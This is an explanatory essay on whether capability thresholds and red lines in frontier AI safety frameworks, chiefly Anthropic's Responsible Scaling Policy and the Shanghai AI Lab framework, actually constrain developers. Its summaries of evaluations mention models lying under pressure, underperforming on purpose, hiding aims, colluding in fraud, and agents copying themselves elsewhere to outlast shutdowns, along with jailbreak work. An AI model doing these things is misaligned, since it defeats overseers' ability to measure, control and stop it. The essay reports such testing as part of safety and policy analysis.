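# Do capability thresholds and red lines in frontier AI frameworks constrain developers?

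## How threshold frameworks are meant to work

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have published policies on severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. In such a policy, usually called a framework, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them, and states what it will do if a model has them. The level of ability that triggers a response is called a capability threshold. Examples of frameworks include the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

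These policies began as promises companies made about their own conduct. Some observers think the thresholds change what companies do. Others think a company can avoid any threshold it wrote through how it words, rewrites or interprets it, or that thresholds bind only when backed by outside checks and law. Knowing how a framework is meant to work helps in judging between these views.

### The if-then commitment

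The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have safeguard Y in place, or not proceed, if a model can do X.

For biological weapons, the developer starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how the harm would come about. For example, someone with a science degree but no weapons expertise might use a chatbot to fill in what they don't know. The developer then sets a threshold at the amount of help that would make this scenario realistic, and tests the model during training, before release and afterwards. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, since failing a half-hearted test is little evidence that the model lacks a capability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, and others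 limit what users can get out of it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops, which may mean holding back a release or, for the most dangerous capabilities, halting development.

Some frameworks have only parts of this mechanism. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had none of the three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists pause commitments among the typical contents of a framework. Most of the twelve companies had made such commitments, but four had made none about halting development.

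METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. OpenAI's beta version followed within months, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for the approach in 2023 and developed it the next year in the essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Part of the appeal was political, because people who disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive could still agree on what to do if one did, and a company would not have to stop anything until then.

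The idea spread through diplomacy when sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. They were supposed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, also found at least twelve and noted that the number had more than doubled during 2025. Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, but eight signatories still had nothing METR could count ten months after the deadline.

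Three of the twenty signatories were Chinese, and none was among the twelve. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* stated in late 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. China had a detailed framework by then, but a research institute had written it.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. At the Seoul summit, Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, had already called for international red lines around risks that the world might find intolerable, according to Concordia's transcript of his speech. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines for AI in 2024, along with a "45-degree law" under which safety should rise in step with capability.

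The method starts by breaking a threat into three parts, which the lab abbreviates as E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model operates. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. On its project page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the lab assigns a different threat source to each of four broad risks: malicious outsiders for misuse, a model's own tendency to undermine control for loss of control, human error or model misjudgement for accidents, and a mismatch between technology and institutions for systemic risks. All three parts matter because capability alone does not determine the risk. A model that writes working exploits is more dangerous inside an agent with access to a power company's network than on a sealed test machine.

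From this analysis come the two kinds of line. A red line marks an outcome that the lab treats as intolerable. A yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead there, and so gives early warning. The lines divide models into three zones, and each zone has a prescribed response:

- In the green zone, the developer may deploy the model routinely and keeps monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control the deployment.
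- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab published test results alongside the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The models ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and none of them crossed a red line.

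| Risk area | What the lab tested | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Hacking puzzles; attacks carried through from finding a flaw to exploiting it | All green |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, fixing errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting opinions through dialogue | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
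| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's aim while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

Some of these verdicts establish less than their labels suggest. The green result for uncontrolled AI research is based on a test for hidden aims. Western frameworks usually use that heading for a model's ability to automate the work of AI researchers, which an honest model could also have. The biological verdict reflects uncertainty, because the lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and wanted detailed threat modelling before going further. The lab also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores in cyber offense, persuasion and collusion.

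Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The framework itself stayed at version 1.0. The report tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Chinese models from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It added 17 harder scenarios to the hacking benchmark. It also tested remedies, which the first report's abstract had not covered. Pitting an attacking AI against a defending one raised the success rate of repairing software flaws by over 30%. Telling agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up from their own past work.

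In the new self-replication test, researchers put an agent in charge of a service and told it to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting copies down. Adding copies inside the shrinking deployment didn't help, so the agent had to start a separate deployment elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, while most models failed. Because the agent was instructed to keep the service alive, the test measures ability more than any drive to survive. The results also don't cover GPT-5.2 or its contemporaries, since the 21 model variants tested came from the 2025 roster.

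The update is also less definite about zones. Its abstract, conclusion and change log place no model in green, yellow or red, though the conclusion calls current risks "manageable". The change log rates the danger of advanced autonomous cyberattacks as low. The roster included GLM-4.7 from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. By August 2026 the company had released GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) ranked close to American models. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Finding flaws is only part of an attack, but by August the update's February rating was a poor guide for developers.

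### Whom the Shanghai framework binds

As far as the public record shows, the framework binds nobody, and no company has agreed to follow its strictest instruction, which is to suspend work in the red zone. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework as a "guideline" for developers of general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is such a developer itself, and it presented its own reasoning model, SafeWork-R1, at the same conference as the framework. Neither roster includes that model or any other from the lab. No Chinese company appears to have adopted the framework either. Tsinghua University's listing of the July report mentions adoption by "international AI safety institutions" but names no company.

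The commitments Chinese companies signed are much looser. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in December 2024, 17 firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a set of safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). They pledged to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. None of these pledges resembles a threshold, so a company could keep all six and still release a model of any capability. The Seoul commitments put more weight on defining critical levels of risk, though they are also voluntary.

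CAICT followed up by asking signatories for details of their practices by March 2025 and pointing them to the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks. A revised text in July 2025 added a pledge on international engagement and broadened the one on frontier risks, without saying what those risks were. Concordia counted five new signatories in addition to the original 17, whereas AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both could be right if the organisers kept the original signatories on the list. The published summaries of company practice were too generic to show what any one firm was doing.

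Regulators' priorities may partly explain the gap. Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and regulators have concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. A lab that follows those priorities has little reason to write a threshold for biological weapons.

Still, a company can hold back a model without a framework. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described a staged release. This looks a lot like the "then" half of an if-then commitment. But Z.ai was not among the twelve companies that METR counted as having a published framework, and without a stated "if", it is hard to know whether Z.ai would do the same with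 its next, more capable model.

OpenAI's framework treats biological and chemical weapons more mildly than the Shanghai red zone does. In the version METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices, people with only a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. That help is measured against what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At a further level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI a good deal of room, but the promise covers models that OpenAI itself builds and releases.

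### Four tests of constraint

A developer can write a detailed framework in good faith and still be free to do as it likes. Four questions help determine whether a framework constrains its developer.

An outsider can tell fairly well from the Shanghai reports whether a model has crossed the threshold, because they name the models and describe the tests. CAICT has also run safety tests and found high risks in some Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results are anonymised. OpenAI's threshold is harder for outsiders to check, because the most informative tests use versions of a model without its safeguards, and the public never gets those versions.

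A commitment to "suspend deployment" fixes the response in advance, while a commitment to "apply appropriate safeguards" leaves the real decision until the model is finished and the company has strong commercial reasons to find its safeguards appropriate. Even the Shanghai red zone leaves open whether development, deployment or both must stop.

Developers can change their own rules. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and they should, since they deal with capabilities that nobody has seen yet. xAI (2026) writes in its framework, "We may change our approach over time". But a developer learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when complying becomes burdensome. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is the main test case.

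The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for signatories that never published a framework, and the Chinese commitments have no binding enforcement either. The consequences of a breach could also include losing customers or senior researchers. However, California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

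## The case that thresholds change what developers do

Few people who promoted thresholds expected penalties to make them work. By October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first policy, they were arguing about what else might. Some of this took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

### The 2023 debate

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development, not a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it. Campaigners for a pause should therefore, in his view, press companies and governments to write that condition into a policy. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

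The plan depended on what testers could measure. Hubinger thought they could find out reliably whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but not yet whether it would try. Early thresholds could therefore rest on ability alone. For models that might be capable of taking over, he wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in the policy, and to fill it once researchers understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A company that reached that point too soon would have to stop and put its resources into studying those workings. Hubinger also made a shrewd political point. Companies give up future revenue more readily than present revenue, so the time to get a promise out of them is before it costs anything. (By the same reasoning, they will like the promise less when it falls due.)

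*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), by Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries. Those industries first decide what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Capability thresholds contain no such figure, so a company can pass all its own tests without anyone having stated whether the remaining chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in fifty. Campos wanted risk experts and forecasters to publish estimates of, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal a model. He also objected to the clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones,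 which he called a "white knight clause" and thought nullified the commitments.

Most of this criticism is about whether the thresholds are in the right place, but even a badly chosen threshold could change a company's priorities. Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, addressed the effect on developers more directly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by "creating urgency around key protective measures", and made a pause more likely if those measures came too slowly.

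Neither Christiano nor Hubinger thought voluntary policies could replace regulation, and Hubinger's plan had governments later turning the policies into law. When a LessWrong reviewer objected in early 2025 that purely voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", Hubinger replied that he had stressed regulation in the post about as strongly as he could.

### The forcing function

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest account of how a voluntary threshold might work. He had joined Anthropic full-time a year earlier to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and he led the rewrite that removed the policy's implied promise to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described a threshold as a forcing function, something that gets an organisation to do work it would otherwise put off. A company works hard to have the required safeguard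 ready because falling short of its own published standard would be embarrassing. This can work even if the promise isn't ironclad, as long as breaking it would be awkward.

Much of the pressure is internal. Once everyone at a company knows that its leaders have publicly committed to a goal, a manager whose decision endangers it will meet objections and may have to defend the decision to superiors. Karnofsky mentions annoyed leaders and performance reviews as possible consequences. Companies get most things done through this kind of pressure, so this account is more plausible than one in which executives put a policy document ahead of their business.

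Karnofsky's claim is also smaller than Hubinger's. He thinks thresholds lead developers to build better safeguards sooner. He never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of RSPs, and he doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly because of an RSP.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Karnofsky's main example is the safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Before Opus 4, it had released all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. It designed the new level, ASL-3, to withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing. The relevant threshold concerned models that could help novices produce chemical and biological weapons.

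Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the company. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had to apply the higher safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. It had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not make it for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and continued testing. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required proof of danger would probably have produced no safeguards in that time.

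The written threshold seems to have required the step, or come very close. Anthropic's rule covered models that it could not clear, and according to Karnofsky, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic presented the step as more of a choice, calling it proactive and pointing out that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. Anthropic also distinguished between models, placing Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 only, according to the Claude 4 system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release.

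Preparations had begun well before. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024. The main new safeguard was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", separate AI systems that monitor what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They target universal jailbreaks, methods that bypass a model's safeguards consistently enough to extract long chains of dangerous instructions. They don't aim to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure for them.

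Once the classifier worked, many parts of the company had to cooperate to deploy it. Engineers had to build it into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap and fast. Others had to handle complaints when it blocked innocent questions, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same safeguards. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved and could point to a goal the company had already published. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, some teams would have cared and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak.

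Anthropic also described the safeguards in a public report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The report proved useful when someone proposed changing the classifiers, because colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

All this evidence comes from Karnofsky, an insider whose job was the policy, and there is no otherwise identical company without a threshold to compare Anthropic with. Still, he acknowledges that he is unsure whether the classifiers deserved all the effort they got. A critic who replied to his post estimated that anyone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely delay someone building a biological weapon, but acknowledged having spent only about five hours thinking about the matter. Even if the jailbreaking estimate is right and the classifiers don't work very well, the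 threshold still led Anthropic to build them.

Karnofsky's view of security is mixed. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to model weights. The RSP led it to concentrate on egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are so large, stealing them under these limits would take a long time, giving the company a better chance of noticing. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from duller improvements across the company.

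Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the bandwidth controls. About a week before activating ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers.

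Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The next level, ASL-4, was far off and unclear. People generally took it to include protection against state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to provide that within about two years except by pausing development or something nearly as drastic. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. If he is right, thresholds stop motivating developers at the levels where the danger is greatest.

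### Mythos and the biology filters

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's conduct more broadly. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed reasons to doubt its commitment to safety, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and the weakening of the RSP. Amodei replied with a list of steps that had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially, which is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two of the steps, strict biology filters and the decision to hold back Mythos, concern model releases. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts the Mythos delay at four months.

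The biology filters grew out of ASL-3, so a written rule explains why they exist, but it doesn't fully explain how strict they are. Amodei's stated reasons for the strictness were worrying results from trials of how much the models help people with biology, and possible attempts at weapons misuse that the company had seen and blocked. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, the version of its new model released to the public in June, has safeguards against tasks in "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". That sounds wider than the narrow class of material that ASL-3 covered.

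The threshold had much less to do with how Anthropic handled Mythos. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had never arranged such a review before internal use of a model. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work only. The public first got access to a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to trusted partners.

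Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for the preview model that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, the company had assessed the risks of known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, but not hacking. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on LessWrong, took the footnote to mean that the RSP had failed to gate the release. A commenter objected that the model's danger was of another kind. The commenter may well be right about the reason, but either way Anthropic's management made the decision and could have made a different one. Mowshowitz also suspects that in several of the cases on Amodei's list, other considerations compelled the company to act.

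The old threshold may have had an indirect effect. Karnofsky thinks work on jailbreaks gave Anthropic skills that will help against other kinds of misuse, and the cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5 could be an example. If so, the threshold made it easier for Anthropic to release a restricted model in June instead of choosing between a full release and a longer wait. This is plausible but hard to check from outside the company.

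### The measures of November 30, 2026

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could last longer if progress disappointed, and that the company was moving more than 100 employees off the teams that build its models, in addition to dozens it had already moved to safety and security work.

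Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

None of these steps followed from a model crossing a published threshold. Amodei called them voluntary and unilateral. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026, LessWrong), he wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for its next generation of models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that no incident prompted the delay. Since April the RSP has stated explicitly that Anthropic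 may pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy doesn't require it, but a company hardly needs a framework for that. Karnofsky's February prediction also still stands, since Anthropic slowed down by its own choice and not because its policy required it.

The delay may also be less substantial than it sounds, because research and development continue while pretraining is delayed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the 14-day rule postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the rule as AI took over more of the research, the group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

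*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei proposed that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was astonished at how short Anthropic's own wait was.

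These forecasts are very uncertain, and they measure lost time, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. Six weeks could help a lot if the company uses them well. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because the leading American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a whistleblower would expose a trick like that.

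## The case that companies can word, rewrite or interpret their way past a threshold

Critics of thresholds worry that a company could do far less than its policy seemed to promise without technically breaking it, which is easiest when the policy is vaguely worded. The steps Anthropic took in November 2026, by contrast, went beyond what its policy required.

### Undefined terms and optional pauses

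The most detailed study of the wording is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by six researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company could dismiss these scores as the product of an unrealistic standard, since no AI developer has had decades to refine its risk management. But SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. Much of what is missing from one framework is therefore already in another. (SaferAI is not entirely detached. Campos, who made similar complaints in 2023, is one of the six researchers, and the organisation helped write the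 framework of G42, which came third.)

Most companies don't define how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state how likely such harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. Google DeepMind's thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company defines none of those terms. Meta aims to bring risks down to "moderate levels". The standards for safeguards are just as loose, and no company sets a measurable target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Two people could read the same framework and test results, disagree about whether the company may release the model, and have no way to settle it.

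Commitments to pause leave companies similar leeway. Four companies shared the top score of 50% on this criterion. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its Critical level but doesn't address withdrawing a model that customers already use. Anthropic, under the policy it had in 2025, would pause the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta's promise to stop applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The companies did better at describing how they make release decisions, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, so outsiders can often find out who will decide on a release, though not what would make them refuse it.

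SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework would do badly, and a company could score well for a threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also considers conduct in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind got a C and Meta and xAI each got a D.

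*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the vague words with numbers that an outside auditor could check. It first compares what the leading companies had written about hacking, for which Anthropic had no threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google's.

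Their proposal is to translate all such wording into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm attributable to AI is the figure with AI assistance minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total would rise to $400 million, and $300 million of that would count against AI. A multiplier then adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is lower for restricted access than for public access, and it can be higher for downloadable weights, because users can strip out the safety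 measures.

The numbers are still very rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. A company could argue about the inputs, as it now argues about what "acceptable" means, but it would have to write them down, and an auditor could challenge a particular figure.

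### Anthropic's rewrite

Even a precise threshold does little to constrain a company that can change it. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports.

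Other revisions relaxed rules that Anthropic had found hard to keep. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that, in one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. The next version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, but a deadline does little to constrain a company that can extend it after missing it.

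Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, changed far more. In the summary of the previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version left that sentence out. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the main changes:

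| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Implied promise to pause development and deployment | No such promise |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment for a later level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers covering two levels ahead | Next level only |
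| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

So Anthropic kept the protections it already had and withdrew promises about harder ones. The goals in the new roadmap are explicitly non-binding, but the company has met some of them. In February it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October. This supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal can motivate a company without binding it, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged that it had been met.

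Besides redefining its threshold for AI research, Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a possible danger under assessment, without setting a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. But on the same day as the change, the company gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability later led management to withhold it from the public.

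Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version on the policy page when Zinner (2026) checked it in mid-November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One of its changes affects the internal pressure that Karnofsky relies on. Anthropic previously promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of that group receives a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but fewer colleagues can now check whether a report leaves out something important.

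### The dispute over the pause commitment

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had given the impression that its commitment was binding and had failed to correct that impression. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and a footnote had always made the commitment conditional on what rivals did.

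Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be right, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

Karnofsky and Anthropic also argue that burdensome thresholds distort risk assessment. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, the people assessing it have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. This is probably true, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a company that assesses its own models, because the same incentive applies to every burdensome threshold that remains in the policy.

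Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also stay unclear for a long time, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Quick tests of biological knowledge no longer settle the question, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results made that much harder.

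Uncertainty is a weaker reason for giving up the pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, it applied them anyway, so the threshold still worked inside the company. The difficulty of the later safeguards seems to have mattered more. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

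Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and must include its reasons for proceeding. However, they think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admitted such risks in a report while justifying the release, that would attract much less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

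In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the old commitment, that promise depends on what the company believes, which outsiders cannot check.

### Competitor clauses

The footnote that made Anthropic's old commitment conditional became broader over time. Under the original 2023 policy, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. It would also argue to the US government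 for regulation.

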